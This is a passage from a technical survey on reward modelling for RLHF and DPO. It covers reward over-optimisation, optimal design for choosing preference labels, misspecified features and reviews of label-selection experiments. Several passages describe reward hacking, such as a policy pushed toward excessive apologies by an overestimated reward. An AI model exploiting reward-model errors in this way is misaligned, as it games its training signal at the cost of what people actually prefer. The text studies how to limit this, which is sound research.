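In practice, this appears as reward over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the predicted reward typically keeps rising during training while people's actual preference for the responses levels off and may then fall. The same happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many responses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

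### Training favours overestimated responses

Suppose the errors in the predicted rewards average out to zero over the responses of the reference policy π₀. They do not average out over the responses of the trained policy, because training raises the probability of responses that the reward model overestimates. With a strong KL penalty, training shifts the average feature vector by about Vθ̂/τ, where V is the feature covariance under π₀. This is exact if the features are normally distributed. The reward model therefore overestimates the gain from training by (θ̂ − θ)ᵀVθ̂/τ. If θ̂ is unbiased with covariance matrix Σ, the expected value is

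trace(VΣ)/τ,

which is always positive. With pairs sampled from π₀ and reward gaps near zero, it equals 2d/(nτ). For 1,000 features and 400,000 labels, the expected overestimate is 0.01 at τ = 0.5 and 0.05 at τ = 0.1.

Reward errors on rare responses can cause far larger losses. Suppose π₀ gives a bad response with probability one in a million, and the true reward of this response is 1 below that of every other response to the prompt. If the reward model overestimates this response alone, by 2.4, the policy trained at τ = 0.1 gives it half of the time. The average absolute error over the responses of π₀ is only 0.0000024, but the loss in the KL objective is 1.1.

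For a response with probability p, the required overestimate is 1 + τ log(1/p). The average error is p times this, so it goes to zero as p shrinks, but the loss does not. The average error on the old data therefore cannot guarantee a small regret for every reference policy and reward model, no matter how small that error is. A uniform error bound would exclude this case if the bad response were in the pool. But even if each of 10,000 prompts had one bad response of probability 10⁻⁶, a pool of 20 samples per prompt would contain only 0.2 of them on average.

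*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, because of this shift, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. This cannot happen in the linear model if the features are correct and the labelled pairs span them, since every error then shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. With a finite budget, the main concern is how fast the variance grows outside the pool.

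### Longer feature differences and new directions

Prediction variance is quadratic in the feature difference. If two new responses differ three times as much as a pool pair in the same direction, their prediction variance is nine times as large. A standard error of 0.1 becomes 0.3, and reducing it to 0.1 again takes nine times as many labels. The predicted reward difference also triples, so its sign is as certain as before, but a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the absolute error, which has grown.

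*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Training pushed the policy towards apologising until the optimisation collapsed. To see how a small error can have this effect, suppose one feature counts apologies, and its true weight is 0 but its estimated weight is 0.2. If responses in the pool contain at most one apology, the model predicts at most a 55 per cent preference where the true figure is 50, which is barely noticeable. But a response with ten apologies scores 2 points too high, and the model predicts that 88 per cent of annotators would prefer it to an equally good response with none.

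As with comparisons across prompts, the variance grows even faster if the new responses differ in a direction where pool pairs vary little or not at all.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues measured this growth in a language model in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators to label the data for a 7-billion-parameter one. During policy training, they measured the uncertainty of the policy's responses as a constant multiple of √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the small model's last hidden state and M is the sum of eeᵀ over the labelled responses plus a regularisation term. The uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the predicted reward and the large model's reward widened, on both dialogue and summarisation data.

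Their matrix treats each response as if annotators had scored it alone, so it includes information that comparisons cannot provide about features that depend only on the prompt. A matrix built from feature differences would be closer to the theory. Uncertainty and error also both rise with the length of training, so their correlation does not prove that uncertainty caused the error.

### Prompts that arrive one at a time

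New prompts can cause the same problem as new responses. The guarantee for ODPO covers only a fixed pool. Scheid and colleagues also study prompts that arrive one at a time, where the developer must choose one pair of responses to each prompt as it arrives. Their Theorem 2 shows that in this setting no selection rule can make the regret on the worst prompt vanish, however many prompts arrive.

The proof needs only two features. Every prompt except the last has two responses with feature vectors e₁ and −e₁, and the last has e₂ and −e₂. The true θ is either e₂ or −e₂. The two responses are equally good in every comparison before the last, so those labels are random and carry no information about θ. The last comparison has a reward gap of 2, so its label favours the better response with probability 88 per cent. Averaged over the two possible values of θ, any method therefore chooses the worse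 response at least 12 per cent of the time and loses a reward of 2 when it does. The expected regret is at least 0.24, however many labels came before. The theorem's bound, e⁻ᶜ/2, is about 0.11 in this example.

The result depends on allowing the prompts to come in any order, including the least helpful one, and on giving each prompt a single label. If the developer could wait for the last prompt before choosing any pairs, a G-optimal design would give that prompt half of the labels.

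The result does not apply to random prompts, because a direction that matters later will usually have appeared earlier. Suppose each prompt is of the second type with a fixed probability q, independently of the others. After N prompts, about qN labels give information about e₂, and the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with that number. If the second type has never appeared, the developer has to guess and loses a reward of 1 on average when it does appear, but the next prompt is then unlikely to be of this type. The expected regret from this case is q(1 − q)ᴺ, which is at most about 1/(eN) for any q, or 0.0004 after 1,000 prompts.

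If q can be as small as 1/N, there is a 37 per cent chance that exactly one such prompt appears. The average regret still vanishes, but the regret on the worst prompt does not.

Policy training is closer to the adversarial case than to the random one, because it selects new responses partly for errors in their estimated rewards. But the developer can sample these responses and send them to annotators.

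### Sampling from the current policy

Kim and colleagues compare labelling only responses from π₀ with labelling responses from the latest policy. They assume that the policy weights w = θ/τ, which determine the best policy π*, have length at most R. They measure coverage by the smallest C for which V(π*) is at most C · V(π), where V(π) is the average feature covariance within prompts. They then take the largest C over all policies whose weights lie within R of w. This maximum can be as large as e²ᴿ but may be much smaller.

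For a learner confined to pairs from π₀, they prove that the expected error in w is at least of order √(dC/n) in the hardest cases, for any method of fitting the labels. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least on the order of dC/ε² labels. The proof uses a single prompt with d responses. π* gives all of them about equally often, but π₀ almost never gives one particular response. If that response has probability 1 in 10,000 under π₀, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains about two comparisons with it.

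On-policy DPO samples each batch from the current policy, has annotators label it, and updates the policy with the usual DPO loss. The first batch needs at least on the order of C labels, because it still comes from π₀. These labels bring the policy close enough to π* that its own samples cover π* better. The next batch is then more informative, the error shrinks again, and so on. Kim and colleagues prove that the error falls by a constant factor in each round, down to a floor set by the batch size. The total number of labels is of order

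R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on d. The coverage C now multiplies a logarithm instead of 1/ε².

For R = 10, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and without the omitted factors, sampling from π₀ takes a million labels. On-policy DPO takes about 50,000, in five rounds of 10,000. Unequal batches are sometimes better. Kim and colleagues show that if C grows fast enough with the distance from π*, the batches should be large early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the policy must be precise. The middle rounds then add little to the total.

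In their experiments, on-policy DPO improved steadily over five rounds of training on summarisation, while DPO on the first batch alone levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through the data. On a general chat benchmark that corrects for response length, the win rate rose from 32 per cent to 45 per cent after three on-policy rounds, compared with 41 per cent after three passes through fixed data. However, the on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, five times as many in total for summarisation, and all labels came from reward models. The experiments therefore do not show how much on-policy training would help if both methods used the same number of human labels.

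*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closer to an equal comparison. The researchers trained small language models in four rounds, with 1,000 newly labelled prompts per round. A large reward model provided the labels in place of human annotators. In one version, the reward model being trained learned only from the latest batch, so it had no more labels than in the first round. The policy was still much better than after the first round, which suggests that the source of the responses matters as well as their number. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best.

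The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the predicted and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was most reliable, because a policy that had over-optimised was hard to correct, even with a better reward model.

### Half from the policy, half from a design

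On-policy DPO still needs on the order of C labels for its first batch. Kim and colleagues remove this dependence with a method that takes two rounds. In each round, half of the batch comes from the current policy and half from their preferential G-optimal design, which the developer computes before training. Their Theorem 4.4 states that batches of order

dR²/ε² · log(1/δ)

are enough, up to further logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in w is then at most ε, measured as the root mean square error in w·φ over responses from π*, relative to the mean for each prompt. Since w = θ/τ, this is a reward error of τε. The theorem assumes that R is of order 1/τ, which keeps the rewards bounded, so the number of labels is of order d divided by the squared reward error. This is the usual rate for an average error when coverage is good.

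Each half has a different role in the proof:

- The design half of the first batch limits the error on every response, including those that π₀ almost never gives. After the first update, no response is more than a constant factor less likely under the new policy than under π*.
- The current-policy half of the second batch can therefore measure the reward accurately where π* puts its probability.

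Without the design, the first batch might miss responses that matter, and the guarantee would again depend on the factor C. If all the pairs came from the design, many labels would go to responses that π* rarely gives. The design bounds the centred variance by d², so the guaranteed error over responses from π* would be dε instead of ε, and reducing it to ε would take d² times as many labels. The proof uses only the design half of the first batch and the policy half of the second, so a developer could label just those pairs and get the same guarantee with half as many labels.

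The theorem also requires ε to be at most of order 1/d, so it covers only batches of at least order d³R² labels. With R = 10 and constants ignored, that is 800,000 labels for 20 features and 100 billion for 1,000. The developer can lower this minimum by choosing prompt shares and response probabilities together. The variance of every pair is then at most of order d, and the same proof works for ε up to order 1/√d. This reduces the smallest batch to order d²R², or 40,000 labels for 20 features and 100 million for 1,000.

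A more basic limitation is that the design has to include every response the policy can give. Kim and colleagues assume finite sets of prompts and responses, but nobody can list every response a language model could give. A design computed from 20 sampled responses per prompt does not guarantee low reward error on responses outside that sample. The experiments in their main text test on-policy training, not the design.

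### Three ways to handle the shift

A developer can prepare for new responses before training, label them as they appear, or keep the policy from producing them.

If the feature differences of new pairs may be three times as long as those in the pool, adding these pairs to the target set in advance can require nine times as many labels. Generating such responses and having annotators compare them is much better, because the long pairs then belong to the query set and, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the largest prediction variance is again d. The gain is smaller with Bradley–Terry labels because longer differences usually mean larger reward gaps. A pair with a gap of 3 gives about twice as much information about its direction as a pair with a gap of 1, rather than nine times as much.

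One way to generate suitable responses is to train policies on random reward weights, as in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The weights vary most in directions about which few labels give information. An improved version of the method collects a batch of pairs from these policies and uses optimal design to choose which to label. This requires extra training runs, and many labels go to responses that the final policy will never give. The method also cannot protect against kinds of responses that none of these policies produce.

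Recomputing the target set after each training round puts the labels on the current policy's responses, but every round requires new labels and another training run. On-policy labels also correct overestimates better than underestimates. If the reward model overestimates a response, the policy produces it more often, so annotators see it and the error shrinks. If the model underestimates a good response by 2 at τ = 0.1, the policy produces it about 485 million times less often than it should, relative to a correctly scored response, and annotators will probably never see it. Responses produced after the last training run are also unlabeled.

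A KL penalty needs no labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is well trained. It also makes the policy improve less, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave part of the model's potential unused.

The penalty also leaves the policy room to move far from the pool. Picking the best of 20 samples gives a KL divergence of at most about 2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). At 14 nats, a policy can always give a response that had a one-in-a-million probability before training. Wolf and colleagues trained policies with a very weak penalty, and these reached about 200 nats before the true reward from the first round fell below zero.

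The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, but not how well the labels inform the change. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, adds a penalty for changes that the labels inform poorly. It subtracts a multiple of √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the policy's predicted value, where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. This is a practical form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed. On summarisation, evaluators preferred AdvPO's responses in 75 per cent of comparisons with standard training, and preferred the standard responses in 18 per cent. When standard training used the same reference responses, the figures were 55 and 39 per cent, so part of the gain came from the references.

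| Strategy | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wide target set, chosen in advance | Labels on responses that the final policy never gives | Kinds of response that nobody generated |
| Target set recomputed after each round | A label delivery and a training run per round | Good responses that the policy no longer gives, and the responses of the final policy |
| KL penalty | A smaller improvement in reward | Rare responses with a large overestimate |

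A developer could combine these strategies. With the six weekly deliveries in Lambert's example, the first could cover a wide pool of responses, the next four could cover responses from the current policy, and the sixth could test the final policy. Every training run would use a KL penalty. Comparing two finished policies takes few labels because the only quantity to estimate is the average win rate. With 10,000 comparisons between responses from the final policy and the original model, the standard error of the win rate is half a percentage point, regardless of the number of features or whether the reward is linear.

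## Misspecified features and results on preference data

The guarantees for predicted reward differences all assume that the reward is linear in known features. With a language model's hidden state as the features, this can hold only approximately. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have not fully examined how good the approximations behind optimal designs are for deep-network reward models.

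### How a small misfit grows

Suppose the true gap of pair b is θ·b + Δ(b), where the misfit Δ(b) is at most ε in absolute value. To separate misfit from noise, let annotators report the gaps exactly. Least squares under the design λ then gives

θ̂ − θ = M⁻¹ Σⱼ λⱼ Δ(bⱼ) bⱼ,

and for any pair b in the query set,

|b·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σⱼ λⱼ |bᵀM⁻¹bⱼ|
≤ ε √(Σⱼ λⱼ (bᵀM⁻¹bⱼ)²)
= ε √(bᵀM⁻¹b).

The second inequality holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square, and the last step uses the definition of M. Under a G-optimal design the prediction variance is at most d, so the misfit shifts the prediction by at most ε√d. The linear prediction also leaves out Δ(b), which brings the total error to at most ε(1 + √d). Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) prove this in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* for designs whose largest variance is at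 most 2d, which gives ε(1 + √(2d)). For a separate target set, the same steps give ε(1 + √ρ(T)) under a transductive design. The design that minimises the largest prediction variance from noise therefore also minimises this bound on the error from misfit.

With 1,000 features and a misfit of 0.01, the bound is 0.33, and more labels do not reduce it. For Bradley–Terry labels with gaps near zero, the standard error of the least certain pair is √(4d/n), which equals ε√d at n = 4/ε² labels, whatever the number of features. That is 40,000 labels for ε = 0.01 and 400 for ε = 0.1. Beyond that, misfit can cause larger errors than noise. Large gaps make the bound somewhat worse. For small misfits, the factor √d in the bound rises to at most √(d/(4κ)), which is 1.5 times as large if no gap exceeds 2.

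The following example comes close to the bound. Let the query set contain every feature difference with entries +1 or −1, and label each one equally often, so that M is the identity and every prediction variance is d. Fix one pair b. Let the true gap of each pair bⱼ be ε if b·bⱼ is positive, −ε if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The weights θ = 0 fit every pair to within ε, but least squares predicts a gap of about 0.8ε√d for b. With 100 features, the predicted gap is about 8ε and the true gap is ε.

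The average error stays small in this example because least squares minimises the average squared error over the labelled pairs. Lattimore and colleagues note that in supervised learning, when the items to predict come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, misfit adds only about ε² to the average squared error, without a factor of d. Training with a strong KL penalty depends on such an average, so misfit harms it less than it harms picking the top-scored response.

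No method can avoid the factor √d for every possible set of features, unless it measures an enormous number of items. The proof, which adapts an argument by Du and colleagues, uses the fact that a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of almost orthogonal unit vectors. Let these be the features of the items. For each item there is a linear function that equals 1 on that item and is close to zero on all others. A reward of 1 for a single item and 0 for the rest is then almost linear, but finding that item takes a search through half the pool on average. In general, finding an item within δ of the best takes at least

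½ exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

measurements, even without noise. With 1,000 features and δ = 2ε, that is about 18 trillion. When δ reaches the order of ε√d, the bound becomes trivial.

A developer's pool may be much easier than this construction. With 1.9 million items and 1,000 features, the construction rules out only errors below about 2.9ε, while the upper bound is about 33ε. The achievable error for a given pool can be anywhere between these two values.

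### Few distinct pairs hide the misfit

If a design labels exactly d pairs, some θ fits their gaps perfectly, whatever those gaps are, so we cannot use the labels to detect that the linear model is wrong.

Suppose the only feature is length, with value 0 for a short response, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a long one, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2. The G-optimal design assigns every label to the short-long pair because it has the largest feature difference. The fitted weight is 0.6, so the model predicts a gap of 0.6 both between short and medium and between medium and long, while the true gaps are 1 and 0.2. The model matches every label but is off by 0.4 on each of the two unlabelled pairs.

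Testing the linear model requires more distinct pairs than features. Even then, an optimal design samples only pairs on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid enclosing all the pairs, so the test can miss nonlinearity inside it.

Labelling more distinct items also limits the damage from misfit. The extrapolation factor of a set of measured items is the largest ratio, over all linear functions, of a function's maximum absolute value on the pool to its maximum absolute value on the measured items. Let λ be the smallest extrapolation factor achievable with q items. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ) from q exact measurements, and that an error just above ε(1 + 2λ) is achievable. With 1,000 features, about 7,700 well-chosen items keep the factor below 45, and measuring the whole pool reduces it to 1.

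If a developer reserves 20 per cent of the labels for random pairs and allocates the rest by the optimal design, the largest prediction variance rises by at most 25 per cent. The random pairs provide a fair test of the model if they are kept out of the fit. The developer can group them, for instance by length, and compare the predicted and observed preference rates in each group. In the length example, the model predicts that 65 per cent of annotators prefer the medium response to the short one, but 73 per cent do. With 1,000 labels on such pairs, this difference is more than five standard errors. A random sample can still miss a large misfit on a rare kind of pair.

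Another option is to give up fixed features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks the uncertainty of a neural reward model within a small subspace of its weights, then chooses the query expected to be most informative about those weights. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian methods in label efficiency. Its update rule, an extended Kalman filter, still linearizes the network around the current estimate, so the quality of that approximation matters here too.

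### Experiments on selecting labels

The easiest test for a design is one where the linear model is correct. Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset with five answers each, reduced the text embeddings to ten dimensions, and multiplied each question entry by each answer entry to get 100 features. They fitted θ to the real rankings and then simulated new rankings from the fitted model. Their D-optimal design over lists needed 150 rankings to match the lowest error that the closest baseline, APO, reached with 500. APO is the uncertainty-based method from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with two answers each and 36 features, the design needed 300 comparisons to match what uniform sampling and the other closest baselines achieved with 1,000.

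The error in both cases was the number of answer pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs. The simulation shows that the design uses labels well when the model is right, but it cannot show how well the design works when the model is wrong.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used a strong reward model as the annotator and a small neural network as the learner. The network took fixed text embeddings as input, and its last hidden layer supplied the features for the design. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each, from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, eight selection rules chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the researchers then retrained the whole network.

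Two D-optimal rules with estimated label weights gave the best and most stable results. The measures were the rank correlation with the true rewards among 500 responses to each test prompt, and the true reward of the response that the model ranked first. Smaller batches worked better. As a shortcut, the rules compute the gradient of the determinant with all candidates included and take the pairs with the largest entries. By the calculation in the proof of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, these pairs have the largest weighted variance. Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality partly because G-optimality would have required them to specify which responses the model must predict.

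Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made all the selection rules more efficient in most cases. The rule that picks pairs with a predicted preference near 50 per cent gained the most. The improvement probably comes from the wider choice of feature differences rather than from better estimates of prompt-only features, because both measures compare responses within a prompt. With ten responses each, 500 prompts allow 22,500 pairs within prompts and about 12.5 million in all. The annotator in this experiment scored every response on one scale. People may find it much harder to compare a good recipe with a mediocre poem, so the gain may be smaller with human labels.

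Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on the original human labels in Anthropic's data. They fitted a linear reward to frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, added labels in batches of 50, and averaged over 50 random splits. The five baselines included a D-optimal rule and APO, which is close to G-optimal design because it labels the pair with the widest confidence interval. The greedy rule had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. The D-optimal rule did well early but then improved little. A rule that labels the closest pairs started slowly and nearly caught up.

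They attribute the plateau to the D-optimal rule ignoring the labels, but their definition of the rule uses the labels to estimate the weights. Another possible reason is that accuracy depends on the signs of small reward gaps, whereas the determinant increases with information in any direction.

Each reward model also chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule beat every baseline at all three label budgets, but its lead over the D-optimal rule was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

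The experiment closest to a transductive design is outside language modelling. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) learn one user's taste in images. They use a V-optimal design, which chooses questions to minimise the average prediction variance over a set of target prompts. In each episode the user makes six choices, each among four images. The features come from CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in a common space.

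For simulated users with linear preferences, the design needed fewer questions than random selection to recover the preferences. The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini choose images in ten styles such as noir and watercolour, so the linear model was no longer guaranteed to be correct. The fitted model predicted about 60 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This accuracy barely fell when training was cut from 50 episodes to 10, but it dropped when the questions were chosen at random.

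### Two tests that train language models

These experiments mostly evaluate the learned reward. Two studies from 2026 train language models on the selected pairs, with opposite results.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Their active rule picks the prompts whose responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

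The active rule did not consistently improve win rates over choosing pairs at random. With a strong reward model as judge, both methods won 50 to 60 per cent of comparisons against the starting model. With a weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90 per cent while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points, so the win rate alone was misleading.

Active selection did help one model, Gemma 2B, on harmlessness. Random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With the active rule, accuracy changed by less than half a point. But the active rule took 20 times as long per round, which is a serious drawback when an AI judge labels pairs almost for free and less of one when each label costs a dollar.

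In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report large gains from active selection. They generated a response to each prompt with each of 30 open models from 12 families, and a selection rule chose one pair per prompt. A language model scored the two responses. An ensemble of small networks, retrained after each batch, supplied the predicted rewards and their uncertainty. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the finished datasets of about 60,000 pairs. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, which scored 0.506 on average on four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

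| Selection rule | Pair it selects | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Least certain preference probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | High and low reward, each drawn from the model's beliefs | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

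Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 after DPO and 0.02 for reward models as significant. Rules that select pairs with large gaps clearly beat random selection for both DPO and reward models. After DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected this way gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the score from the full original dataset.

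InfoMax is the closest of these rules to G-optimal design. Reward models trained on the data it selected did about as well as those trained on randomly selected data, and models trained with DPO did significantly worse. But InfoMax differs from G-optimal design in three ways. It uses the uncertainty of the preference probability instead of that of the reward gap. It adds the uncertainties of the two responses, which ignores the errors they share. It must take one pair from every prompt, so it cannot shift labels to the prompts where they are needed.

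The DeltaQwen result shows that a good dataset for DPO need not be informative about rewards. DeltaQwen uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It gave the highest average after DPO but by far the worst reward model. DPO trains directly on the text of the selected responses, so a pair with an excellent and a poor answer can be useful even when the better answer is known in advance and the label therefore carries almost no information under the Bradley–Terry model.

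The selection rule alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree, since both favour large predicted gaps. Several other differences could:

- **Candidate pool.** Responses from one policy tend to be similar in quality, so even the largest gap among them may be small. Responses from 30 models of very different sizes offer much larger gaps.
- **Predicted rewards.** Oh and colleagues take them from the policy's own probabilities, and Melikidze and colleagues from an ensemble trained on the labels.
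- **Judges and metrics.** In the online study, the win rate came from the same kind of judge that labelled the training pairs. The other study used separate benchmarks, but more than half of the lead of DRTS over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time or computed a design that minimises the largest prediction variance over a target set. Their results, one negative and one positive, are therefore not evidence for or against G-optimality. Both studies also used small models, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds at 70 billion parameters or more.

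### The largest error remains unmeasured

| Study | Source of labels | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Simulation from a fitted linear model | Answer pairs in the wrong order |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | Rank correlation, reward of the best of 500 |
| Zhao and Jun | Humans, and a linear simulation | Accuracy on held-out pairs, reward of the best of 8, share of settled signs |
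| Schacht and colleagues | Linear simulation, GPT-4.1-mini | Error in θ, accuracy on held-out choices |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models, GPT-5 | Win rate and benchmark accuracy after training |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Benchmarks after training, reward model benchmark |

None of these studies measured the largest reward error over a target set. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on this error but evaluate the ranking of the answers. Zhao and Jun come closest, with a simulation of 100 pairs and 15 features. They count the pairs whose estimated reward gap exceeds its estimated uncertainty, treating the sign of the gap as settled for those pairs. Their method settled more signs than each of the five baselines after about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, but the count is based on the model's estimated uncertainty, not its actual errors. Han and colleagues instead choose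 pairs by a criterion tied to the trained policy's performance.

A reward model can have high accuracy and still make a large error. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, a model that gets only the dangerous request wrong is 99.9 per cent accurate.

When a reward model simulates the annotator, the true reward of every response is known, so the largest error over pairs is easy to compute. Within a prompt, it is the largest signed error on a single response minus the smallest, with overestimates counted as positive. For the test set of Shen and colleagues, which has 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, scoring the million responses would cover about 250 million pairs. The simulated annotator would have to choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, because if it always chose the better response, the labels would not determine the scale of the rewards.

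With human annotators, the true gap must itself be estimated. Measuring the gap of one nearly tied pair to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels, so checking 1,000 such pairs takes 400,000. This is practical only for a short list of important pairs, such as responses to dangerous requests.
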